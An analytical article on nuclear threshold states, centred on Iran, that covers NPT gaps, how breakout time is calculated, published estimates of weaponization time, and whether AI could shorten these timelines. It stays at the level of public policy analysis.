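# AI and Nuclear Breakout Timelines for Threshold States

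## What a nuclear threshold state is

A nuclear threshold state is a country that has no nuclear weapons but could make one within months of deciding to. Iran is the leading case. For more than twenty years, other governments have tried to estimate how long Iran would need to build a weapon from its existing capabilities, and they have based diplomacy, sanctions and eventually military strikes on those estimates. The estimates rest partly on how fast scientists and engineers have worked in the past. AI systems now do a growing share of this kind of work. Would they shorten the time a state like Iran needs to build a weapon, and if so, which parts of the process would they speed up?

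### Fissile material and enrichment

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, so a state has to produce it in specialized plants. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the fuel. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020), a teaching text from a disarmament center in Vienna, lists reactor fuel as a use for separated plutonium, alongside weapons if the isotopic composition is suitable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs around the world, sets the "significant quantity", its yardstick for the material in a first weapon, at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

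Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, and weapons grade is roughly 90%. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium to any of these levels, so a country that enriches its own reactor fuel already has much of what it would need to enrich uranium for a weapon. The percentages are a poor guide to how much work remains, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. This is why the Reuters correspondent Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, calls 60% "a short step" from weapons grade.

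### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Writers on proliferation often use "latency", "hedging" and "threshold" interchangeably. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Levite and Dalton (2026) distinguish the three. Nuclear latency is capability that accumulates as a by-product of a peaceful program (or a non-nuclear military one), with no plan to use it for nuclear weapons. Nuclear hedging is deliberately building the option to make a weapon without exercising it. The threshold is the most advanced stage of hedging, when a state has everything it needs to build a first nuclear device about three to six months after its leaders give the order.

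Levite and Dalton also place these on a scale of time, and call all the figures rough estimates.

| Status | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than 2 years | General technical capacity, no weapons orientation |
| Hedging | More than 6 months | A deliberate option that it can still reverse |
| Threshold | 3 to 6 months | A program for fissile material, basic weaponization and delivery |
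| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a crude first device |
| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft |

The three-to-six-month timeline is for building a nuclear device, which may need much more work before it becomes a warhead on a missile. A state could have a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium but have done little work on a warhead. It might build a device within that time but need much longer to make a weapon it could deliver. Another state might have done the warhead work and have the missiles, and lack only the fissile material.

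In this account, threshold status has five attributes, which a state may develop at different rates. The first is fissile material. The second, weaponization and system integration, covers the people, know-how and facilities needed to build a working warhead around the core. The third is delivery vehicles to carry the warhead to a target. The fourth, militarization, covers the command and control, doctrine, training and security an armed force needs to hold such weapons. The fifth, policy and strategy, is a plan for moving quickly if ordered to and for benefiting politically from the option until then. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, described much the same thing on television in February 2024. He said that a car needs a chassis, an engine and a gearbox, and that Iran had made the parts, each for its own purpose.

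Analysts mostly assess the first attribute because outsiders can observe and measure uranium. They usually estimate breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. Levite and Dalton accept the reasons for this focus but warn that it can give very misleading results. If AI sped up warhead engineering and nothing else, an estimate that counted only uranium would not change.

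### Japan, India and Pakistan

Japan has had many of the necessary technical capabilities, especially reprocessing, since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could likely develop nuclear weapons within months. That timeline alone would make it a threshold state. But they also require a threshold state to want the option of building nuclear weapons and to have a plan for exercising it. They find little public evidence of active plans in Japan, though the government is reviewing its long-standing non-nuclear principles. Japan therefore has the intentions of a latent state but the timeline of a threshold state, so it doesn't fit a scale that places latent states more than two years from a weapon. The simplest fix is to define threshold status by timeline alone and treat intent as a separate fact about each country. Under that definition, anything that speeds up the work, including AI,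 could make more countries threshold states without their governments having decided to seek that status.

India is harder to classify. It stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, with China and Pakistan on India's borders, wanted to keep the option of producing weapons, according to US documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. Levite and Dalton put India at the threshold before that test and say it likely stayed there until it decided, in the late 1980s or early 1990s, to manufacture weapons. It openly tested weapons in 1998. But Levite and Dalton also write that a state has arguably passed the threshold once it has produced cores and weapons components, assembled or not, and India must have produced at least one set for the 1974 test. The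 two statements are consistent only if one experimental device does not count as a weapon and a state passes the threshold when it starts building a stockpile. That line is defensible, but it means a test explosion alone does not show that a state has passed the threshold. South Africa, by contrast, built a handful of weapons in secret without carrying out its planned test. The Soviet Union and the United States had discovered in 1977 that it was preparing a test site, before it had made any highly enriched uranium, and pressed it to stop.

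Pakistan marks the upper edge. In the early 1990s it reportedly began to manufacture nuclear weapons while keeping the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart. Analysts at the time spoke of being a "screwdriver turn away". Levite and Dalton place such a state beyond the threshold, since it would need only hours or days to assemble a bomb, and an adversary has to treat it as armed. (Their scale attaches the same phrase to the stage that is still weeks from a weapon, so the term is a loose one.)

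A government that stops at the threshold can satisfy its hawks without alarming everyone else, postpone the decision on whether to build weapons, and ask for something in return for restraint. Sweden's exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s brought it civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit commitment of protection from the United States. Taiwanese officials in the 1970s and 1980s said explicitly that the threshold was their goal. Some thirty states explored nuclear weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most stopped short or turned back, and several US allies are now considering the option again. Staying at the threshold invites attack and costs money, because plants deteriorate and knowledge and staff are lost even where the material does not decay.

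### What the treaty forbids

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. According to the reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Article II forbids all other parties from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons or nuclear explosive devices. Article III provides for inspections to keep nuclear energy from being diverted to weapons.

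Threshold status depends on the treaty's failure to define "manufacture", an omission the negotiators knew about. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, the United States told other governments during the talks that they could enrich uranium and stockpile it as long as both the process and the product were under inspection. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, reproduces the testimony of the American negotiator William Foster, who said Article II would not forbid enrichment and stockpiling for a peaceful program.

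Levite and Dalton explain the gap as a concession needed to get states to sign. Many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could still build one in an emergency, by leaving the treaty on ninety days' notice and using the same plants and material to make weapons. The negotiators assumed that weapons-grade material was hard to make and hard to hide, and that few states without weapons would accumulate much of it. Centrifuge enrichment has weakened both assumptions, because the technology has spread and states can build and run plants far more covertly than the negotiators imagined.

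The gray zone has limits, though nobody has defined them exactly. The Arms Control Association holds that the presumption of peaceful purpose lapses once a state diverts material or does nuclear work in secret. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* adds other danger signals, such as security beyond what a civil plant needs, or a program that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a great deal for weapons. Iran's enrichment to 60% seems to fit the last description, since Levite and Dalton see no plausible civil purpose for the resulting stockpile. Still, no international rule bans enrichment to that level as such, and Iranian officials have long maintained that their capabilities are lawful.

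The IAEA is responsible for verification, but its routine authority covers only nuclear material and related activities. Unless the UN Security Council grants it broader powers in a particular case, it has no mandate to investigate warhead work, missiles or military preparations, so four of the five attributes normally fall outside its remit. It can report to its 35-nation Board of Governors that a state has refused access or failed to declare material, but it cannot directly attest that a weapons program exists.

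The agency's safeguards are inspections, measurements, seals and cameras. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check that the declaration is correct and complete. While the record is unbroken, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning it can say where the material and equipment are. The system works only as long as the state lets inspectors in. An awkward side effect is that a state can use the inspections to document, with an international agency's authority, how close to a weapon it has lawfully come. Levite and Dalton think the Iranian case partly showed this.

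### Iran's program and the wars of 2025 and 2026

International concern about Iran's program has grown since 2003, when the IAEA confirmed allegations of secret nuclear work there. In July 2015, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and allow close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. From 2019, Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60%, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing.

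On June 13, 2025, Israel began air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. Murphy writes that in twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were running. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. The agency estimated that when the strikes began, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites or verified where that uranium is.

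A second and much larger war began on February 28, 2026, when Israel and the United States jointly attacked Tehran and other cities. Iran responded with missiles and drones and tightened its grip on the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) lists a ceasefire on April 8 and a memorandum between Tehran and Washington on June 18, with 60 days to reach a final agreement on the nuclear program and sanctions. The memorandum required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, and it would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them, US officials said in Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Grossi responded that "intentions are not enough", according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). By July 10, Trump was calling the ceasefire over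 while agreeing to more talks, The Straits Times reported in *Trump: US agrees to Iran talks, ceasefire over* (2026). The August 17 deadline passed without a deal.

News reports differ on how much the 2026 war has affected Iran's nuclear program. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* mentions hits on nuclear facilities since February. The Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since the 2025 campaign. Both can be right if the later hits were small, but outsiders can do little to check without inspections.

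In early December 2026, the United States and Iran are still at war and talks are deadlocked. The United States carried out limited strikes on Iranian air defenses in early November, during Qatari mediation, according to Associated Press' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026). It is also blockading Iranian ports. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, from December 4, reports that Iran's top security official calls the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and that Trump thinks it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal, a position its security chief repeated in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On December 5, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in Doha that diplomacy remained possible if Washington was serious.

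Over the same months, AI systems have become much better at technical work. The strongest public models run as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, are some months behind, so a government under sanctions can get fairly close to the frontier without an American company's permission. Most of this work happens entirely on computers, but a weapons program also needs enrichment plants, workshops and people who know how to run them.

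## Breakout time and how it is calculated

Breakout time begins when a state's leaders decide to produce weapons-grade material for a weapon, whether or not anyone outside notices. For Iran, which has had no plant for separating plutonium, the material is uranium, and breakout time ends when the centrifuges have produced enough uranium enriched to about 90% for one weapon. That uranium is still a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which is the form centrifuges process. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations, states explicitly that the endpoint is a quantity of gas and not a bomb. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, said in FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) that at that point Iran "would have the raw materials".

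Every country has a breakout time in this sense. For a country with no enrichment plant, it includes the years needed to build one.

### The calculation

Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units, the standard measure of the effort it takes to raise the share of uranium-235. In general form the calculation is short:

Breakout time = set-up time + (enrichment work still to do ÷ work the centrifuges can do per day)

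Set-up time is the time a state needs to switch its plants from lower grades to weapons grade and to bring any spare machines into use. The remaining work depends on how much uranium one weapon needs and how enriched the starting stock already is. Daily capacity depends on how many machines are running and how well they perform.

Breakout time depends heavily on the enrichment of the starting stock, because nearly all the unwanted isotope, uranium-238, is removed long before the enrichment percentage looks high. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. Weapons-grade uranium still has about one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235.

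Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate hearing that Iran, with uranium enriched to 60%, was "way more than 90%" of the way to weapons grade, Navy Times (2026) reported. Wright also put the 60% stock at roughly a ton, more than twice the IAEA's figure. Robert Goldston, a Princeton professor who works on arms control, says 99% of the centrifuge work is done at 60%, according to AP's *What we know about Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026).

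In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) show the arithmetic behind a breakout estimate for Iran's program as of May 2025. They calculate that producing enough uranium for one weapon takes about 4,000 units of enrichment work starting from natural uranium, but only 96 starting from uranium enriched to up to 60%. The comparison is rough because the two figures assume different amounts of uranium-235 left in the waste, but it suggests that about 98% of the work is already done in a 60% stock. At the combined capacity they estimate for Iran's Natanz and Fordow plants, about 130 units a day, the remaining enrichment would take about a month from natural uranium and less than a day from the 60% stock.

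Lincy and Milhollin call their one-day result a theoretical minimum, with every machine running continuously at its expected rate. They allow about a week for five weapons and up to two weeks for eight. General Michael Kurilla, then head of US Central Command, told the Senate in June 2025 that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly one week, and enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks. On those figures, the second through tenth weapons take about a day and a half each, which leaves around five days of the first week for something other than steady enrichment, presumably set-up. The figures are too round to be strong evidence, but like the division, they suggest that enrichment itself may be the smaller part of breakout time for a state with plenty of 60% uranium and a large working plant.

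### How much uranium makes one weapon

The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, counting only that isotope. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains that much (25 ÷ 0.6), the figure Fortune (2025) attributes to the agency. Dividing Iran's 440.9 kg by 42 gives 10.5, so Murphy reports ten weapons. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) also lists 184.1 kg at up to 20% and more than eight tonnes at 5% or below.

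Small changes in the assumptions move the count. "Up to 60%" means that some of the uranium may be less enriched, so Lincy and Milhollin calculate with 54%. At that level the stock would hold nine significant quantities, which is also Goldston's number. But they assume that a weapon needs only 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which Iran could make from 33.6 kg of its 60% stock, and by that measure 440.9 kg is enough for thirteen. (They credit Iran with up to eight, from a slightly smaller stock in May, which is fewer than their own figures imply.)

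The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the 440.9 kg as uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA counts only the uranium, which is about two-thirds of the compound's weight. Anyone who took the briefing's description literally would conclude that Iran had enough for seven weapons.

The 25 kg figure is the IAEA's "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material with which one cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for processing losses, and the agency uses it to set inspection goals. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, complains that people often assume it is a recipe or a minimum, which it was never meant to be.

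Those who think the IAEA's quantities are too high point out that states with nuclear weapons have built warheads with less material. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore argues that the inspection system has a gap if a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the IAEA's figure. Closing that gap would be expensive, because halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among its members.

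The Arms Control Association, by contrast, thinks a state that has never built a nuclear device would probably need the full 25 kg or more, because it would waste some in manufacturing. Both positions are reasonable, because inspectors should worry about the least material a skilled builder could use, while forecasters want to know how much a beginner would need.

The assumed amount of weapons-grade uranium affects breakout time much more when the starting stock has a low enrichment level. Assuming 20 kg instead of 25 kg removes a fifth of the enrichment work, which shortens a one-year breakout time by about ten weeks and a one-week breakout time by at most a day or so.

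### Estimates for Iran, 2013 to 2025

Before the interim nuclear deal of 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges of its oldest type and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one weapon after further enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated a breakout time of as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. The institute assumed that Iran could use its entire stock of near-20% uranium. Secretary of State John Kerry put the breakout time at "about two months" and promised that a full agreement would extend it to "a minimum of a year", according to a critical essay from the Foreign Policy Research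 Institute (2015).

The 2015 agreement lengthened breakout time by limiting Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges. Iran could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67%, which contained only about 200 kg of uranium, not nearly enough for one weapon, and it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated that a breakout would then take about 12 months, a target it had chosen to leave time for a response. Dan Coats, director of national intelligence under President Trump, gave a similar figure in January 2019, while Iran was still complying.

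Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, disputed the one-year estimate in The New York Times. He wrote that it was "laughable" to suppose Iran would use only the 5,060 permitted centrifuges when it would keep roughly 14,000 more as spares. A reply published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, agreed that Iran would use the spares, but objected that installing and balancing them would take considerable time. Extra centrifuges matter only if the breakout is long enough for the state to install them. A year allows time for that, but a state that needed only a week would finish before they made any difference.

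Once Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, the estimates fell quickly. By June 2020 they ranged from three to six months. In March 2022 a State Department official said Iran might need as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress in early 2023 that Iran would need "about 12 days", as reported in International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said "probably one or two weeks" in an interview transcribed by Iran Watch. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* gives the same range for US intelligence estimates before the strikes of June 2025. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate that May was "probably less than one week".

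Official estimates of breakout time barely changed after March 2022, though Iran kept adding to its stock. Kurilla said the 60% stock had almost doubled in the six months before June 2025. Once Iran had enough 60% uranium for one weapon, adding more did little to shorten the time to the first weapon and mostly increased the number of weapons that could follow. Breakout time therefore didn't reflect most of the growth in Iran's capability during those three years.

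Breakout time is "estimated rather than calculated", according to the conflict-research organization Crisis Group, which notes that experts reach different answers from the same numbers. They disagree about how well the centrifuges perform, how many would break during the switch to higher enrichment, how fast Iran could install more, and how much uranium it would waste. The oldest centrifuges have a long public record that newer models lack, and the United States reportedly runs a set of the old ones to test its assumptions. In a worked example, the Washington Institute calculates a breakout time of one month but warns that this assumes perfect performance, which was unlikely even apart from the foreign sabotage of Iran's program.

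### What the measure leaves out

Breakout time covers only the time needed to produce the material. Turning the enriched uranium gas into a working device would take further months, or perhaps a year, by most official estimates. Five years before the strikes of June 2025, the Arms Control Association warned that people keep mistaking breakout time for the time it takes to build a bomb, which makes the danger look more immediate than it is and can be used to justify a military strike.

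Analysts also calculate breakout time for an unlikely scenario, in which a state races openly to produce enough material for one weapon at sites inspectors already know. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has made such a dash, probably because it would risk detection before success and invite an attack on the plants it needed. The US government judged that Iran was more likely to use secret facilities, a route known as sneak-out, though the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether that is still the assessment. Levite and Dalton presume that sneak-out would take longer than breakout but think the difference would be extremely hard to estimate. The goal of a single weapon is also doubtful, because the state would be relying entirely on one untested device. Several weapons would require more material and more time.

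Breakout time also does not show what a government intends. Between mid-2019 and mid-2020, Iran's breakout time fell by half or more, yet the State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance, and its officials said they would reverse them in return for sanctions relief.

Defenders of the measure reply that material is easier to observe and count than the rest of a weapons program, and that it is also what Levite and Dalton call a critical bottleneck. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) calls it "the long pole in the tent", the part that takes longest and so determines when a weapon is ready. Breakout time also gave negotiators something to bargain over. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that it was a useful way to quantify American goals and organize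 talks on technical limits.

That defense was strong in 2015 and is much weaker for Iran in 2025. When producing the material took a year, it took at least as long as building the device, so limiting enrichment limited the whole project. By May 2025, producing the material would have taken about a week and building the device would have taken months, so analysts were measuring the shorter step most carefully. Breakout time is still a good measure of how tightly an agreement restricts enrichment, but it is a poor predictor of when a state close to the threshold will have a weapon.

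### What AI could change

AI might help a state get more from the centrifuges it has by improving their performance, reducing breakdowns or planning the switch to higher enrichment. It cannot supply uranium or more centrifuges, or reduce the separative work that a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium requires, which is set by physics. As a hypothetical example, if AI raised a plant's output by 20%, a one-year breakout would shrink to ten months. A one-week breakout would shrink by about a day, and probably less, since set-up may take up much of the week.

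Know-how can shorten breakout time. American officials concluded that if Iran had returned to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would still have been less than a year, because it had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, wrote in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a breakout. If AI could give a state some of that knowledge in advance, breakout time under an agreement that limited only machines and uranium would be shorter than its negotiators expected. But Iran learned by operating centrifuges, and it is uncertain how much of that experience software could replace.

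AI might save more time, possibly months or years, for a state that still has to design, build and expand its plants, but the physical work also takes months or years. Levite and Dalton stress that production depends on trained people, equipment, special materials and infrastructure, and that moving from a pilot plant to near-industrial scale is difficult and costly. Iran has faced a version of this problem since June 2025. Before it could enrich any of its 60% uranium further, it would have to recover the material and get enough centrifuges running again.

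## How long it takes to turn fissile material into a weapon

Weaponization time is the further time a state needs to turn weapons-grade material into a working device or a deliverable warhead. The state must convert the enriched uranium gas to metal and make the metal into a core. It must also manufacture the other components and test them without nuclear material. For a deliverable weapon, it must then fit the device to a missile or an aircraft. Published estimates for Iran range from about two weeks to three years, largely because they assume different end points.

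### Where the count stops

A crude device would explode but might be too big or too delicate to put on a missile. A tested device is one the state has set off. A missile warhead has to be small, light and able to survive the flight. A usable arsenal means several such warheads, a way of producing more, and armed forces trained to handle them.

US government estimates usually stop early on this scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, they cover producing the material and completing the remaining steps to a device "suitable for explosive testing", meaning one that is ready to test but untested. A state can also skip the test, as South Africa did and as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

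The kind of weapon a state builds is partly a political choice, and Iran's preference may have changed. Toward the end of the Biden administration, reports suggested that Iran was considering a bomb that would be hard to launch on a missile but would still deter attack to some degree. Mojtaba Khamenei, who has succeeded his father as supreme leader, sees less value in such a bomb and wants a warhead that could eventually fit a long-range missile, according to US intelligence described in Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Much of that intelligence predates the 2026 war, so it is weak evidence of what he wants now. If it is still accurate, the shortest estimates are for a type of weapon he doesn't much want.

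### The estimates for Iran

In June 2025, American officials gave reporters very different estimates within about a week. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*, by Lillis and Cohen, cites four people familiar with a US intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target. On the day President Trump ordered the American strikes, an intelligence summary for the Joint Chiefs of Staff put Iran months from a device, according to *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear*, from CBS News. The estimates are compatible because only the longer one includes delivery.

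Independent analysts make the same distinction. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* gives one estimate for an accelerated effort that draws on Iran's earlier research, and a much longer one for a program that ends with a missile warhead and the infrastructure to produce more. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, speaking to PolitiFact, distinguished a device from a "small light" one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), Defense Secretary Leon Panetta split the estimate similarly in January 2012. The table also includes the pre-war figure that sources gave Reuters, published in Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

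| Whose estimate | End point | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossad, 2025 | Crude device | 15 days | CSIS |
| US intelligence, before the June 2025 strikes | A bomb | 3 to 6 months | Arab News |
| One US agency, June 2025 | A device | 3 to 8 months | CBS News |
| Institute for Science and International Security | First crude weapon | 6 months | Institute for Science and International Security |
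| State Department, 2022 | Device ready to test | About 1 year, without the material | Congressional Research Service |
| Kimball, 2025 | Small, light device | 1 to 2 years, without the material | PolitiFact |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Missile warhead and serial production | 2 years | Institute for Science and International Security |
| Panetta, 2012 | Weapon in a delivery vehicle | 2 to 3 years | Congressional Research Service |
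| US intelligence, June 2025 | Weapon delivered to a target | Up to 3 years | Lillis and Cohen |

Most of the estimates agree fairly well when grouped this way. Iran would need between three months and a year to build a device, and one to three years to build a missile warhead. Some of the figures include the time to produce the fissile material, but that added only a week or two for Iran in 2025.

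Mossad's estimate of 15 days is the outlier. CSIS attributes the gap to different end points, since Mossad estimated the time to a rudimentary device and American analysts estimated the time to a deliverable weapon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other American estimates for a rudimentary device are still months long. If producing the material took about a week, Mossad's estimate left about another week for everything else, which is plausible only if Iran had already done nearly all the other work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed something like that when he told Fox News that shared intelligence showed Iran working on "a secret plan to weaponize the uranium", Lillis and Cohen reported. US intelligence agencies, which had seen much of the same information, assessed that Iran was not building a weapon. So the two governments also disagreed about how much of the work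 Iran had done.

CSIS gives the American estimate for a deliverable weapon as "at least three months", which is hard to reconcile with the three years other officials gave for the same goal. Three months fits a nuclear device much better, so the estimate is probably mislabeled.

Estimates also differed within the US government. Central Command, which would have had to fight Iran, believed Iran could get a usable weapon sooner than the civilian agencies did. A source told Lillis and Cohen that Central Command's head, General Kurilla, "would want to be prepared for the most challenging contingency". Planning for the worst case is sensible for defense, but it produces estimates of the shortest time Iran might need rather than the most likely time.

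Most of the other figures are also closer to minimums than to forecasts. The Joint Chiefs summary's estimate of three to eight months assumed no technical or logistical delays. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2022 that the one-year estimate accounted for gaps in Iran's knowledge and reflected its "fastest reasonable path" to closing them.

American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a device fell from about a year in April 2022 to three to six months by June 2025. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months", without explaining his assumptions. Either Iran had filled some gaps in its knowledge, or analysts had begun to assume a cruder device. Nobody has said publicly which, though there is some evidence for both.

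### The Amad Plan

US officials and the IAEA believe that Iran ran a secret program, the Amad Plan, until late 2003 to develop a nuclear weapon for its Shahab-3 ballistic missile. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) traces the work to a physics research center in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s, the work had become a set of projects under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who later founded a successor organization. Iran denies that the Amad Plan existed and says it never had a coordinated weapons program.

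The IAEA (2011) described four kinds of activity:

- People and companies linked to the military tried to buy relevant equipment and materials, sometimes successfully.
- Iran tried to develop undeclared ways of producing nuclear material.
- It obtained weapons-related documents from a clandestine supply network.
- It worked on a weapon design of its own and tested components.

The agency found this information "overall, credible", because it came from many independent sources and was consistent about the people, dates and technical content. The agency added that some of the work might still be going on.

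By 2015 the agency had more information and reached a narrower conclusion. It found a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, some uncoordinated activities afterward, and no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. Director General Yukiya Amano told the IAEA board that the work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills. That is well short of a finished weapon, but an estimate of weaponization time depends on how useful those skills were, which the finding leaves open.

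The Amad Plan was weakest on nuclear material. The IAEA judged that one of the plan's processes for preparing uranium was technically flawed and worse than what Iran's declared program already had. For uranium components, the agency had information only about preparatory work that used no nuclear material.

By 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for several weapons. But according to the Congressional Research Service's reading of IAEA reports, it still had no viable weapon design or suitable detonation system. It may also have lacked experience in producing uranium metal. Iran would have to close these gaps, among others, before it could build a device.

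Iran could draw on its old work from the Amad program. When the program stopped, its staff fully recorded what they had done, according to information the IAEA received. Israel and some outside experts contend that Iran secretly preserved key parts of the effort. The Institute for Science and International Security explicitly assumes the use of earlier Amad work in its six-month estimate for a crude weapon. But records are less useful without the people who did the work, and many of them are now dead.

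### Work to shorten the final steps

In 2024, reports began to suggest that Iran was doing research that would let it build a weapon faster if it later decided to. CSIS writes that American and Israeli sources had reportedly found new computer modeling and explosives experiments by March of that year. In October 2024, Israel destroyed Taleghan 2, a building at the Parchin military site where it suspected such research was taking place. By February 2025, American and Israeli intelligence services had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists exploring a faster, cruder way to build a bomb.

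American officials still maintained that Iran had not restarted its weapons program, but their public wording changed. In early 2024, the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment said that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable nuclear device. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence left that sentence out of its later reports on Iran's nuclear program. It wrote instead that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce one, if it so chooses" (reproduced in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*).

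Modeling and experiments of this kind can shorten weaponization time without being part of an ordered weapons program, so the American position was not contradictory. But such work makes counting "from the decision" less useful, because a government that lets its scientists prepare for years before deciding will have a short weaponization time by that measure, even though the whole effort was long.

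The evidence for this preparatory work is mostly leaked intelligence, which Israel had a motive to publicize. The IAEA found no coordinated program, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, repeated that finding in March 2026. The finding is only weak evidence that Iran was doing nothing, because the agency had little access to places where such work would happen.

### The estimate since the strikes

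After the strikes of June 2025, US intelligence lengthened its estimate of how long Iran would need to produce the fissile material and build a bomb to between nine months and a year. The estimate had not changed by early May 2026, two months into the second war, according to three sources in a Reuters report published by Arab News. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, was not surprised, since the recent American strikes had not focused on nuclear targets and, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material.

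This is the latest public American figure. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service said the current assessed timeline for weaponization was unclear, and the 2026 threat assessment does not discuss Iran's weapons work.

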